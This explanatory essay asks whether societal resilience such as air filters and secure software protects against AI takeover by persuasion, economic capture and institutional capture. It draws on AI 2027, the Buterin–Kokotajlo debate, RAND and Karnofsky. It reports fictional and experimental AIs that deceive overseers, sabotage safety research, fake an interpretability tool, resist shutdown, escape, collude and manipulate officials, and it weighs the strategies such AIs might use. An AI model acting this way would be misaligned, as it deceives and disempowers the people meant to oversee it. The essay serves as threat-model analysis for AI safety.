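# Whether resilience to attack protects against AI takeover by persuasion and economic power

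## What resilience means and how an AI could gain power without attacking

In the debate about AI risk, resilience is a society's ability to live through harm that it failed to prevent. Its supporters want clean indoor air, secure software and backup power, so that an attack made with the help of AI does limited damage. Some of them also expect these measures to protect against AI takeover, in which AI systems gain power that people cannot take back. But an air filter that can remove a pathogen from a ministry cannot stop the minister from following an AI's bad advice, and an AI that sought power might gain more of it through such advice than through a pathogen.

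### Resilience, prevention and alignment

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science by more than 100 experts, defines resilience as a society's ability to "resist, absorb, recover from, and adapt to" the shocks and damage that general-purpose AI might cause. Its examples can be applied to a cyberattack on a hospital. The hospital resists the attack by requiring more than a password to log in, which makes a break-in less likely. It absorbs the shock by dividing its network into sealed-off parts, which limits the damage to a few machines, and by running the wards on backup systems. Offline copies of its data let it recover without paying a ransom, and reporting the incident helps other hospitals adapt.

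Resistance fits awkwardly in this list because it overlaps with prevention. It includes anything that makes a shock less likely, and the same experts count screening DNA orders for dangerous sequences as a resilience measure. The argument over takeover is mostly about a narrower idea, the ability to withstand harm that nobody prevented.

Alignment, prevention and resilience would each counter an AI-designed virus at a different stage. Alignment is the effort to make an AI use its abilities in line with human intentions, and a well-aligned AI would refuse to design the virus. Prevention would stop the attack later, for instance when a DNA supplier turns down the order. If both fail and the virus gets into the air, resilience measures such as air filters would keep most people from inhaling it. Bengio and colleagues see resilience as an extra layer of protection because technical safeguards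 may fail, but they find little concrete evidence on how well most resilience measures work against AI risks.

Their version of resilience goes beyond filters and generators to include measures against manipulation, such as media literacy, automatic detection of AI-generated content and legal liability for people who spread it without disclosing that AI made it. But nearly all of these measures are aimed at fakes, and hardly any would apply to an AI that advises a minister openly as an AI.

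### Misaligned AI and takeover

A misaligned AI pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) distinguish misalignment from misuse, where a person directs the AI to do harm, and from systemic risks, which come from the way AI fits into society and can arise without any system behaving badly. They add that real cases will often mix the three.

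Misalignment can start with a small mismatch in training. In one experiment Bengio and colleagues describe, researchers trained an AI to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the AI ignored it and went to the old spot. In another, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were right without making the answers any better. The second result is more worrying here because the training rewarded a skill an AI would need to win trust it does not deserve.

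The usual argument for why such an AI would want power is that power would help it achieve whatever goal it has. An AI trying to prove theorems or sell shoes could do more with extra money and computers, and it couldn't continue if someone switched it off. So most long-term goals give an AI some reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown, even if it doesn't value either for its own sake.

AI 2027, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, suggests that training could also directly instill a habit of seeking influence. Gathering resources and impressing people help with many tasks, so training rewards them repeatedly. In the scenario, the AI at first works out each time that they will help it serve its users. That reasoning uses computing power and gradually drops away, leaving an AI that seeks influence for its own sake. AI 2027 presents this as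 a best guess about AI psychology. Laboratory tests have shown something weaker, that a model can treat oversight as an obstacle when nobody has named it as one. According to Bengio and colleagues, models told to reach a goal "at all costs" have switched off simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. That instruction encouraged extreme behavior, so the result is only weak evidence of what a model would do unprompted.

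Takeover is a transfer of decisive power from humans to AI systems that humans cannot reverse. It is close to what the *International AI Safety Report* calls loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. But loss of control can happen without takeover. An AI that copies itself across the internet and cannot be removed is beyond control, but it may have no say in how a country runs. The report also distinguishes active loss of control, where AI systems work to undermine oversight, from passive loss of control, where people hand over so many decisions that they gradually lose control. The passive kind resembles gradual disempowerment, a loss of human influence that no AI needs to plan.

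In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) distinguishes between the point of no return (after which human decisions no longer change the outcome), the moment when AIs are visibly in charge, and the moment when everyone is dead. By the definition above, takeover happens at the point of no return, and people might go to work as usual for years afterwards.

### Four routes to power

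An AI could reach that point by force, persuasion, economic capture or institutional capture. Force means killing, disabling or threatening people, or attacking the infrastructure they depend on. An AI that shuts down a country's power grid and demands that nobody touch its data centres has used force.

An AI could gain power by persuading people who already hold it. Suppose a minister asks her AI adviser whether AI should run the tax office. The adviser has given excellent answers for a year, but this time it leaves out the best arguments against the idea. Even a sensible minister might agree. Bengio and colleagues report a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants labelled data with an AI's help. Participants were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes when a correction took extra effort, or when they already had a favourable view of AI. Labelling data is very different from governing,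 but ministers are also short of time and may not make the extra effort to correct an AI.

Economic capture is decisive control over money, firms, computing power or production, with or without legal ownership. For example, one AI might handle the purchasing, staffing and shipping for most of a country's factories. The shareholders would still own the factories, but no human manager could keep them going for a week without the AI. In institutional capture, an AI gains effective control of the decisions of a government or other body while its formal structure stays in place. For example, a regulator's board might still meet and vote, but the AI would have written every paper in front of it and chosen the options.

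In practice, each route would help the others. For example, people let an AI manage factories because its advice has been good, the factories' profits make politicians reluctant to interfere, and a captured regulator approves the next expansion. Meanwhile, society's dependence grows, meaning the harm it would suffer if people stopped using the AI. This makes it harder to carry out a withdrawal, which means taking back the access, authority or resources that people have given the AI. An AI with enough factories could also build weapons, so force becomes easier even if the AI has not yet hurt anyone.

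### The race ending

AI 2027 presents this as a story, told month by month at first. It has two endings, and the relevant one is the "race" ending, named for the race between the United States and China.

In 2027 a fictional American company, OpenBrain, is about two months ahead of its Chinese rival, DeepCent. Its best system, Agent-4, is misaligned. Its goals are to keep doing research, keep gaining influence and avoid being shut down. Adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some alignment research, which suggests that Agent-4 may be sabotaging the work. A whistleblower leaks the safety team's memo to the *New York Times*, and Congress issues subpoenas. But the evidence is circumstantial and a pause might let China take the lead, so a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4.

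Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to be loyal to Agent-4. By November 2027, OpenBrain has 400,000 copies of Agent-5 working inside the company. Agent-5 can tell what evidence would make the committee slow down, so it makes sure none appears and supplies plenty of reassuring evidence instead. By December, Cabinet officials, military leaders and powerful members of Congress can talk to Agent-5 directly, and almost all of them do so for hours every day. They would struggle to work without it and would miss it like a best friend.

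AI 2027 leaves open whether even a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, could talk an ordinary person into betraying their country. Its Agent-5 does normal office politics and lobbying, only very well, and AI 2027 suggests the plot would still work if Agent-5 were no better at this than a typical corporate lobbyist. Agent-5 could attempt a coup in December 2027, but people could probably still shut it down, so it continues to be helpful.

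Next it gains an industrial base. In 2028 OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public, the economy booms, and the authorities almost always accept its recommendations. Agent-5 convinces the American military that China is using AI to build terrifying new weapons, while the Chinese AI makes the same case in Beijing. Both governments set up special economic zones that are free of red tape and have AI as the central planner. Wall Street invests trillions of dollars. By the end of the year the zones are producing a million robots a month, and most of the new capacity goes into building more capacity. In 2029 the two countries agree to end the arms race and replace both AIs with a shared successor, Consensus-1. It carries out a bargain between the two misaligned AIs, though people believe it will serve everyone.

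Consensus-1 kills people only in the last stage of its takeover. By 2030 the robot economy has filled its zones and much of the ocean, and it gets permission to expand into areas where people live. After about three months of building around them, the remaining humans are too much of an obstacle for Consensus-1. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, lets them spread silently until almost everyone carries them, and triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors.

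The AI therefore spends more than two years winning trust and building its industry with almost no attack. The exceptions are that Agent-5 sabotages the company's monitoring and, the story allows, may blackmail an occasional stubborn official when it is sure of getting away with it. Nobody needs a respirator or a backup generator during this time, and secure software would not obviously help, since OpenBrain has put Agent-4 in charge of its cybersecurity. The narrator of AI 2027 later says that humans probably last had any plausible chance of keeping control in December 2027, about two and a half years before any attack that an air filter could help against.

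All of this is a thought experiment, which can be coherent without being likely. AI 2027 aimed at accuracy and drew on trend extrapolation, wargames and expert feedback, but it describes itself as one of many possible futures. It compares guessing the strategy of an AI more capable than humans to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found that measurable progress had moved at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. By November, however, the group's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI was already speeding up AI research by an amount the scenario had placed five months later. These figures bear on when such events might happen, but not on whether trust would come before weapons.

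Paul Christiano, who leads the Alignment Research Center and used to head AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, expects that force could come much earlier. He estimates a 1 in 3 chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year (Patel 2026, *Paul Christiano*, an interview). In the scenario as Häggström (2026) retells it in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, AI agents gain control of the company that made them and copy themselves out. They then take over the internet's infrastructure and finally overthrow the US government. Secure software and systems that can run offline would matter a great deal in that scenario, before the AI had won.

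The dispute is therefore about which stage of a takeover the defences can stop. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued that defensive technology could prevent the scenario's ending. Kokotajlo (2025), who co-wrote the scenario, agreed in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* that careful countermeasures could foil any particular plan for a takeover by "hard power", including bioweapons, if a rival company with a well-aligned AI prepared them in time. He also agreed that slower AI progress would leave more room to build such defences. But he challenged Buterin to write his own version of the story, in which the misaligned AIs either fail even though company bosses and political leaders already trust them, or never win that trust.

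## The case that resilience would stop a takeover

Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, objects that the attacker's powers grow enormously in the scenario while everyone else's defences do not improve. People can cure cancer and even ageing by 2029, and nanobots are an emerging technology by 2030. Yet when the bioweapons arrive in mid-2030, people seem to have no better filters, tests or vaccines than they had in 2025. Buterin accepts the scenario's technology for the sake of argument and asks what happens if both sides have it.

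He argues that an AI that already had a comfortable position might decide not to risk an attack if any attack would probably fail at least in part. He doesn't claim that people would win an all-out biological war against the AI, and he thinks such a war would be extremely dangerous whatever they did.

### Defences that improve along with the attack

In the scenario, the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories and solar farms by 2030. Buterin argues that if robots can do that, the second-strongest AI can fit every building with lamps, filters and sensors by the same date. He agrees that doing this in a few years would often be unrealistic in today's world.

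This requires a second AI that is nearly as strong and on the defenders' side. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Buterin said that the danger of one AI's lead depends on how capability grows. If one AI is twice as capable as another and both double in capability every year, the leader is still only twice as capable five years later. But if growth speeds up as an AI improves, the gap widens, and a sudden leap, such as a discovery that multiplies computing power by 100, could let the leader take over before anyone catches up. Buterin therefore wants AI technology to spread widely. He worries that a race to build one dominant, well-behaved AI would leave people with no countermeasures if that AI turned out to be misaligned.

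Kokotajlo fears that even a six-month lead would be too long, because the stronger AI might think of a strategy the defenders had missed or sabotage their preparations. Tom Davidson, another AI researcher, replied in the same discussion that six months seems tolerable when a takeover and building physical defences both take years. His reply is good for a takeover that has to wait for factories, but weaker for a cyberattack, which could be over within hours.

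Abram Demski, who works on AI alignment theory, objected that the best AIs in AI 2027 all belong to one coalition. The defensive technology would therefore come from the same systems that people needed protection from, and those systems could supply poor versions of it. A shorter gap wouldn't solve this problem. In the race ending, even the second-strongest AI joins the bargain behind Consensus-1, which fits his objection. Buterin's argument works only if at least one strong AI stays out of any such bargain, and none does in the scenario.

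### Protecting targets or hunting attackers

Buterin wants more defences that "armor the sheep" and fewer that "hunt down all the wolves". The second approach would mean finding anyone who might build a bioweapon, and its extreme form requires one dominant power to watch everybody. Rival countries would see that power as a threat. Worse, a capable AI could take over the surveillance system and turn it against the people who built it. An air filter in a school gives an AI much less to take over, and it works against a virus no matter who released it.

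Kokotajlo also prefers armour where it is available, but he thinks sometimes it isn't. Societies deal with murder mostly by catching murderers, because it wouldn't be feasible for everyone to wear body armour. He thinks the same applies to superintelligence, because the world might cope with some misaligned AIs, but not if they are the most powerful ones. Buterin supports alignment work, transparency rules for AI companies and slower AI progress. They disagree about how much defences could still save if alignment failed.

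### The arithmetic of an airborne virus

Buterin describes three layers of biological defence. Ventilation, filters and ultraviolet lamps would remove or disable much of the virus in indoor air. Automatic tests would detect infections within hours, so that people could quarantine early. Treatments that strengthen the immune system in general would make people harder to infect, even with a new virus.

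He suggests that better air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, early quarantine by 3 and stronger immunity by 1.5. That means better air leaves a quarter of the original transmission, quarantine leaves a third of that quarter, and immunity leaves two thirds of the remainder:

1/4 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 1/18

The combined cut is 18-fold, within the range of 10 to 20 that Buterin gives. A disease's basic reproduction number is how many people one infected person infects on average when nobody is immune. An outbreak grows while the number is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1. Estimates for measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, usually run from 12 to 18. An 18-fold cut would bring the top of that range down to 1, where an outbreak would neither grow nor shrink.

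Buterin concludes that no existing airborne disease, even measles, could still spread, but this is true only towards the top of his range. A 10-fold cut would leave measles with a reproduction number between 1.2 and 1.8, so it would still spread, though far more slowly.

The three factors are rough guesses, and multiplying them assumes that the layers don't interfere with one another. But they might, since people in quarantine, for instance, can still infect their families at home, where good filters may be rare. The factor for testing is the least reliable against a virus designed to spread unnoticed. PCR, the standard laboratory test during the Covid pandemic, can only find known genetic sequences, so Buterin's plan needs cheap sequencing that can flag an unfamiliar virus. Without testing's factor of 3, the reproduction number falls only 6-fold, so a disease that starts at 18 is still at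 3.

The arithmetic also assumes that the protection is everywhere. Suppose instead (the example is not Buterin's) that some settings have all three layers and the rest have none. If half of transmission would normally happen in the protected settings, their contribution to the reproduction number falls from 9 to 0.5. The unprotected settings still contribute 9, so the total is 9.5. Defences that cut transmission 18-fold where people install them therefore cut it by less than half overall. The table gives the result for other levels of coverage, and for a less contagious disease whose reproduction number starts at 3.

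| Share of transmission in protected settings | Disease that starts at 18 | Disease that starts at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 3 |
| 50% | 9.5 | 1.6 |
| 90% | 2.7 | 0.45 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.17 |

An outbreak of the less contagious disease stops growing once coverage reaches about 71%, but an outbreak of the more contagious one still grows at 90%. An AI designing a weapon would have strong reason to aim for something like the more contagious disease. So the landlords, school boards and building regulators who decide on coverage matter at least as much as filter quality.

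Buterin admits that these measures don't cover mosquito-sized killer drones, which appear in the scenario from 2029, or "mirror life", organisms built from mirror images of the usual biological molecules. He thinks neither could give an AI the sudden, clean victory in the scenario. Kokotajlo can imagine a messy war instead, but he expects humans to lose it if the first superintelligence is misaligned and already has the trust of its company and the government.

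### Whether secure software favours the defender

Sensors and automatic tests are not much use if an AI can hack them. Many security experts think attackers will always find a way in, but Buterin believes that the "endgame" of cybersecurity strongly favours the defender. If only the attacker has a superhuman bug finder, he will find plenty of bugs. But once developers have one too, they can run it on every version of a program before release, and the attacker has nothing left to find. Buterin also points to a fall in bugs per thousand lines of carefully written code, but this is weak evidence because the figures come from a survey he had an AI compile.

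He expects bugs to remain where people struggle to define what they want the software to do, and where security isn't worth the cost. He thinks neither exception applies to the systems that keep people alive.

The best evidence for his view so far comes from formal verification, which means writing a mathematical proof that a program meets a precise specification and having a computer check every step. Often the specification rules out memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't touch. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* attributes 70% of security vulnerabilities to these errors. Proofs used to take experts years, but in October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* described how the company's AI, Claude, had proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries in a project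 with the verification company Theorem. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

These proofs cover only 239 entry points that developers use for testing, with inputs under 64 megabytes, on a mathematical model of Linux and a RISC-V chip, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Real systems use x86 chips far more often than RISC-V chips, and x86 chips are harder to model. A week later, Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, presented a proof that covers the complete run of a Linux program on x86. That is only one program, but progress in this field is clearly fast.

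Even a perfect proof protects only what it covers. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes a test that ran a verified program 105 million times without a memory error in the application's own code. The test found two bugs, both outside the part that the proofs covered. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove and on what assumptions. This makes Buterin's first exception more important than he allows, because what critical software should do can also be difficult to define. For example, a proof might show that a hospital's ventilation system never crashes and obeys only its administrator, but not that the administrator was wise to give an AI the password.

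The emergency over the programming language PHP, also in October 2026, is evidence about the years before any endgame. PHP runs about 70% of websites. Whittaker (2026) recounts in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over* that researchers found several worrying bugs in 2024, but they went unfixed because they didn't seem exploitable. In 2026 the security team Calif, working with AI, turned two flaws more than a decade old into working attacks that could let an outsider run code on a server without logging in.

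Calif told the PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, and the two spent months helping the largest web hosts prepare before the public fix on 21 October. Somebody else also knew before the fix, because Amazon recorded an attempted attack on 17 October, according to *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026). Attacks surged once the fix was out, and some sites went into maintenance mode as a precaution. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators spending the day working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the fix and how to tell if it had installed.

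No wave of mass hacks had followed by 30 October. Whittaker credits the coordinated preparation, but also luck, since the flaws were hard to exploit. Defenders with AI had mostly acted before attackers did, as Buterin would predict. But many servers were still running vulnerable versions of PHP after the fix came out, so it had the same coverage problem as the air filters. The problem was milder, because a few hosting companies run a large share of the world's websites and could protect them all at once. That concentration would also help an AI that had gained influence over those companies.

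Repairs may also fall behind discoveries. Anthropic used another of its models, Mythos Preview, to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model estimated that it had found 6,202 serious vulnerabilities. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, have checked 1,752 of them and confirmed 90.6%. According to Whittaker, the PHP Foundation gets more and more bug reports while its number of contributors stays about the same. Even if Buterin is right that defenders will eventually have the advantage, attackers could still be ahead when a misaligned AI arrives.

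### RAND's analysis of extinction

Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, looked at the problem from the attacker's side in their 2025 report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. They tested the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would want to. The lead author, Michael Vermeer, explained the work in the Scientific American article *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*.

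They found no plausible way for an AI to kill everyone with nuclear weapons. Even if it launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, the blasts, fallout and nuclear winter would leave survivors, because people are too numerous and spread out.

The RAND team found pathogens harder to dismiss. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand survivors could eventually rebuild the population. A combination of pathogens could probably kill close to 100% of people, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The team did not rule out extinction by this route, but could not determine whether it was likely.

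The third mechanism was deliberate heating of the planet. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for centuries. A few hundred megatons of them, less than the world's annual plastic production, could make the Earth uninhabitable. The report, as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, calls this a true extinction threat that may refute its own hypothesis. The report leaves unclear what AI would contribute.

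In all three cases, the team concluded, an AI would fail unless it had four things:

- the goal of causing extinction
- control over the physical systems involved, such as chemical plants
- the ability to persuade people to help it and to hide what it was doing
- the ability to keep running without people to maintain it

The overall finding was that extinction is not plausible unless someone intends it, and that even then the attacker would face major obstacles. This supports Buterin's view that killing everyone is much harder than the scenario makes it look. Vermeer's advice is also similar to Buterin's. He recommends fewer nuclear weapons, limits on heat-trapping chemicals and better pandemic monitoring, which would all help whether or not the attacker was an AI.

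But extinction is much harder to achieve than takeover. An attack that left 800,000 people alive in remote valleys would count as a failure in RAND's analysis, yet those people would have almost no power. The Existential Risk Observatory replied to RAND that an AI already in control could easily kill off the population and would be in no hurry. It could, for instance, order some people to make weapons under a false pretext. Isolated communities are an obstacle to an AI that has to kill everyone quickly, but one already in control could take centuries. The robot economy in AI 2027 also meets two of RAND's requirements before any attack: control over physical systems and freedom from human maintenance.

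### Buterin's three preconditions

Buterin acknowledges that his defences depend on three conditions. Local authorities, whether human or AI, must run physical security, and the leading AI must not control all of them. That AI must also be unable to hack every country's or city's defences and disable them at once. Finally, it must not control the flow of information so thoroughly that nobody wants to do the work of defending themselves.

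Only the second of these conditions is mainly about technology. Whether physical security stays in local hands depends on institutions, and Buterin thinks it could go either way. Some countries have local police forces and others have national ones. Governments might get lazy and all rely on one supplier (his example is the American software company Palantir), or they might choose a mix of local and open-source systems. In the race ending they go further and put a single shared AI, Consensus-1, in charge. Sensors that can't be hacked from outside wouldn't protect a city that had asked Consensus-1 to run them.

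The condition about information concerns persuasion, and Buterin proposes to meet it with a more varied media landscape and personal AIs that are loyal to their users. Without something like these, his biological defences might fail before any attack, because people have to want them. Suppose an AI hacked no filters but convinced enough landlords and officials that cleaning indoor air was a waste of money, so that coverage reached only 50% instead of 90%. In the illustration above, the more contagious disease would then have a reproduction number of 9.5 instead of 2.7.

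## The case that a misaligned AI could avoid the defences altogether

Critics of resilience think a misaligned AI might never need to attack, or might need to only once nobody could resist. If so, a country could install every filter Buterin asks for and still lose control of its future. This concern differs from that of an AI persuading landlords not to clean the air in their buildings, because that AI would still be preparing for an attack.

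### The argument in premises

The critics' argument concerns physical resilience and secure software. It can be set out like this:

1. Resilience lowers the damage from attacks.
2. An AI can gain decisive power without attacking anyone.
3. An AI that foresees strong defences against attack will choose another route.
4. So resilience leaves that route open, and a misaligned AI would probably take it.

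Almost nobody denies premise 1. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, doubts only that the defences would be ready in time. In the online discussion Kokotajlo started about Buterin's essay, Yudkowsky asked where he could find the AI that talks people out of AI-induced psychosis, and why nobody had built it beforehand.

Buterin disputes premise 2. He thinks even a superintelligent persuader might well fail against people who have a slightly weaker AI on their side.

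Premise 3 fails if an AI attacks even though the odds are bad. An AI that expects its developers to replace it within months might prefer a small chance of success to certain deletion, or it might overrate its chances. In AI Futures Project's story *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), the American government orders the shutdown of Agent-4, which escapes, offers its services to dozens of governments, hides back doors in military software and helps terrorists make viruses. Even then, it and a Chinese ally put their chance of a takeover at only 10%. These odds deter them from an all-out attack, as premise 3 predicts, so they bargain instead and get three quarters of outer space in return for leaving Earth alone. But they bargain by threatening an attack, so better biodefence would presumably have got humanity a better deal.

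Buterin's own case for deterrence relies on premise 3. An AI that decides not to attack can keep gathering influence. Buterin could reasonably answer that people are much better off alive and with time to think than dead. But although this kind of deterrence prevents a massacre, a takeover could still continue.

An AI might also prefer a peaceful route to power even without filters pushing it there. In AI 2027, Agent-5 cares more about reliability than speed. It would lose almost nothing by waiting a few years if the prize is the resources of space, but it could lose everything in a failed coup, because humans still have nuclear weapons and more physical power. Alex Kastner first wrote a related scenario with a military coup, then decided that an AI able to defeat the army with robots could probably manage a gradual political rise instead. These are judgements made in writing fiction, so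 they are weak evidence about real systems. Agent-5's patience also depends on having no rival that is about to overtake it, and Agent-4 does have one in the other story.

### An AI that helps choose the defences

Kokotajlo's main reply to Buterin is about who would build the defences. By the time the bioweapons arrive in AI 2027, the company's leaders and the government have trusted the AI for years. A trusted AI could advise them against building a defence, so that it wouldn't have to break through one. Kokotajlo also imagines that the leading companies spend 2028 buying up, partnering with or crushing their competitors, which would leave hardly anyone else to build the defences.

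Davidson wondered whether an AI could withhold ideas for good defences without being detected. Suppose OpenBrain's employees ask the AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the experts had an excellent idea that the AI had missed, that would be some evidence of misalignment, and the company could train the AI to stop withholding ideas.

Kokotajlo answered with an analogy to OpenAI. Many people would like the company to reform its governance to guard against concentrated power. If outside experts listed their ten best reforms, OpenAI would quite possibly be carrying out none of them, yet there is no consensus that this shows bad intent. Similarly, a misaligned AI could fund plenty of showy defensive projects and neglect the few that would stop it.

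Lukas Finnveden, another participant, thought the analogy understated what a united company could do. He argued that a few non-profits can't sway OpenAI, but the American government and most of civil society together probably could, and that OpenBrain's whole staff would have similar influence over its own AI. Kokotajlo accepted this. He had been picturing leaders who trust the AI and a few junior employees who don't. Davidson admitted that OpenBrain probably wouldn't make the effort his test requires.

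The argument is strong once leaders trust the AI, and much weaker before then. It is also stronger for some defences than for others. One commenter, Viliam, suggested that an AI could design a virus together with a filter that stops every virus except that one. This is implausible for ordinary air filters, which catch particles by size and which people can make without AI. It is more plausible for a new vaccine or a test for unfamiliar viruses, which people might be unable to check without the AI's help. This seems a good reason to install simple defences such as air filters early.

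Kokotajlo also thinks local defences would prevent a sudden wipeout but not defeat. Even if no AI could hack the French power grid, for example, France would still have to beat an army of robots and drones from the world's two largest economies. The United States could guard against this by dividing its military among different AIs. He expects it not to, because this would slow the race with China, because officials decided in 2027 that the AI was safe, and because the AI would be lobbying against the division.

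Kokotajlo challenged Buterin to write an alternative scenario, with one page on defences that people could start on today, one on where events diverge from AI 2027, and up to three more continuing the story to about 2035. He predicted that Buterin would get stuck on the tools meant to help officials resist persuasion. Nobody in the scenario can build them before 2028, and by then Agent-5 may be undermining anyone who tries. He added that he hoped he was wrong. The exercise would help find gaps in a plan, but it can't show how likely either story is.

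### A takeover that breaks no law

A trusted AI might also have little need to commit crimes. Police can act only once someone has broken a law, and only in their own country. If an AI could gain decisive power legally, the police couldn't stop it, however good their own AI was.

Other defenders also face legal limits. A security company can protect its clients' servers but has few rights to act elsewhere, and an army usually can't act against its own citizens. If the owner of a suspect AI thinks it is harmless, others may have no right to switch it off. A misaligned AI can break the law whenever it expects to get away with it, so the law restricts the defenders more than it restricts the AI.

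An AI could handle purchasing for a thousand firms that all signed up because it saves them money. The firms could lobby openly for lighter regulation. The AI's influence would grow every year, but the police would never have grounds to intervene.

However, police are only one kind of legal defence. A competition authority can block a merger without accusing anyone of a crime, and a parliament can ban something that is currently legal. An AI attempting a lawful takeover must therefore stop the people who can change the law from acting against it, by persuading them, gaining control of their institutions, or becoming so useful that they don't dare act.

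The takeover in AI 2027 is mostly lawful by this standard. Governments approve the economic zones, the weapons and the shared successor. The rule-breaking is small and well hidden. For example, Agent-5 builds a fake tool for reading its own thoughts, which gives accurate results in every test and then falsely reports that those thoughts are harmless. Police could in principle act on such fraud, but only if they discovered it.

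### Whether one open route is enough

A layered defence can work even if every layer has holes, because the next layer may stop whatever gets through. But this is true only if the layers block the same route. If one route is enough for a takeover and nothing blocks it, the AI can take that route and avoid all the other defences.

This is true almost by definition, since it assumes that one route is enough. It matters a great deal whether the assumption is right. Suppose that force, persuasion, economic capture and institutional capture each have a 50% chance of working, independently of one another, and that resilience cuts the chance for force to 5%. (These numbers are invented.) If any one route is enough, the chance of a takeover is the chance that they don't all fail:

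Before: 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 94%

After: 1 − 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 88%

If the AI needs all four, the chance is much lower to begin with, and resilience cuts it tenfold:

Before: 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 6%

After: 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.6%

The same filters are therefore nearly useless in one case and excellent in the other.

None of the three routes without force looks sufficient alone. Persuasion fails if people change their minds, and even Agent-5 probably could not have survived officials doing so in December 2027. Money isn't enough because a court can freeze an account and a government can seize a factory. An AI is also unlikely to gain control of a ministry unless somebody there trusts it or depends on what it provides.

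The four routes look more like parts of one path, on which trust brings wealth and both bring control of institutions. The critics' argument still holds, because physical resilience doesn't block any part of that path (unless the path needs force at the end). But one path is easier to defend against than four separate routes, since defenders could block it at any essential step. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes a similar point about catastrophes in general. It argues that each step towards a catastrophe needs its own evidence, and that blocking an essential step lowers the risk from that path, though someone still has to check for ways around the block. In AI 2027, if two committee members had voted differently, the story would have reached its other ending, in which the company shuts Agent-4 down.

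### Winning by numbers

The AIs in these stories end up far more capable than people. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2022 that they wouldn't have to be. In Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, he imagined AIs that could each do roughly what a person working remotely from a computer can do, and whose advantage would be their large numbers.

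His estimate relies on the fact that training an AI takes far more computing power than running it. He assumes a system that arrives around 2036, takes 10³⁰ calculations to train and needs 10¹⁴ calculations per second to run. The computing power that trained it could then run it for:

10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

That is enough to run about 300 million copies for a year each. Karnofsky points out that this is more than 1,000 times the staff of Google, more than 100 times the American armed forces, and roughly 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The figure depends directly on how much computing power he assumes it takes to train and to run the AI. If running it took ten times as much, there would be about 30 million copies, still more workers than any company has.

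The copies could then earn money, rent more computers and run more copies, so Karnofsky thinks their number could quickly reach billions. Their economy could become at least as big as the human one. They would also need somewhere to run where people couldn't easily switch them off. He suggests they might use promises, deception or blackmail to get human allies to rent servers and buy property for them. The site would officially belong to a person, so the authorities might find it hard to detect.

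The economic version of the critics' argument comes from Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, which explains how AIs could become rich without an attack but not how they could rule without one. By "defeat" Karnofsky means that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, and he explicitly leaves out subtle manipulation. The AIs he describes spend their money on weapons and military robots. They also look for security holes from the beginning, so secure software would hinder them.

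Karnofsky also assumes that the AIs cooperate against people, which is why he expects little help from a balance of power between companies. Davidson disputes this kind of assumption in the discussion with Kokotajlo. He argues that a misaligned AI might do better by informing on the others, because humans can offer it a deal backed by courts, while a fellow conspirator can offer only its word. Finnveden doubts that people would offer enough, and he expects AIs much smarter than humans to find ways of sharing power that don't depend on trust. Neither Davidson nor Finnveden has any cases to support his view, so Karnofsky's conclusion still depends on the AIs cooperating.

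### Gradual disempowerment

Karnofsky's AIs and Agent-5 both plan to take power, but Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose power even if no AI wanted to take it.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the idea that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because they need people. Citizens influence these systems on purpose when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because almost nothing works without human labour and thought. Kulveit and colleagues think this second kind of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

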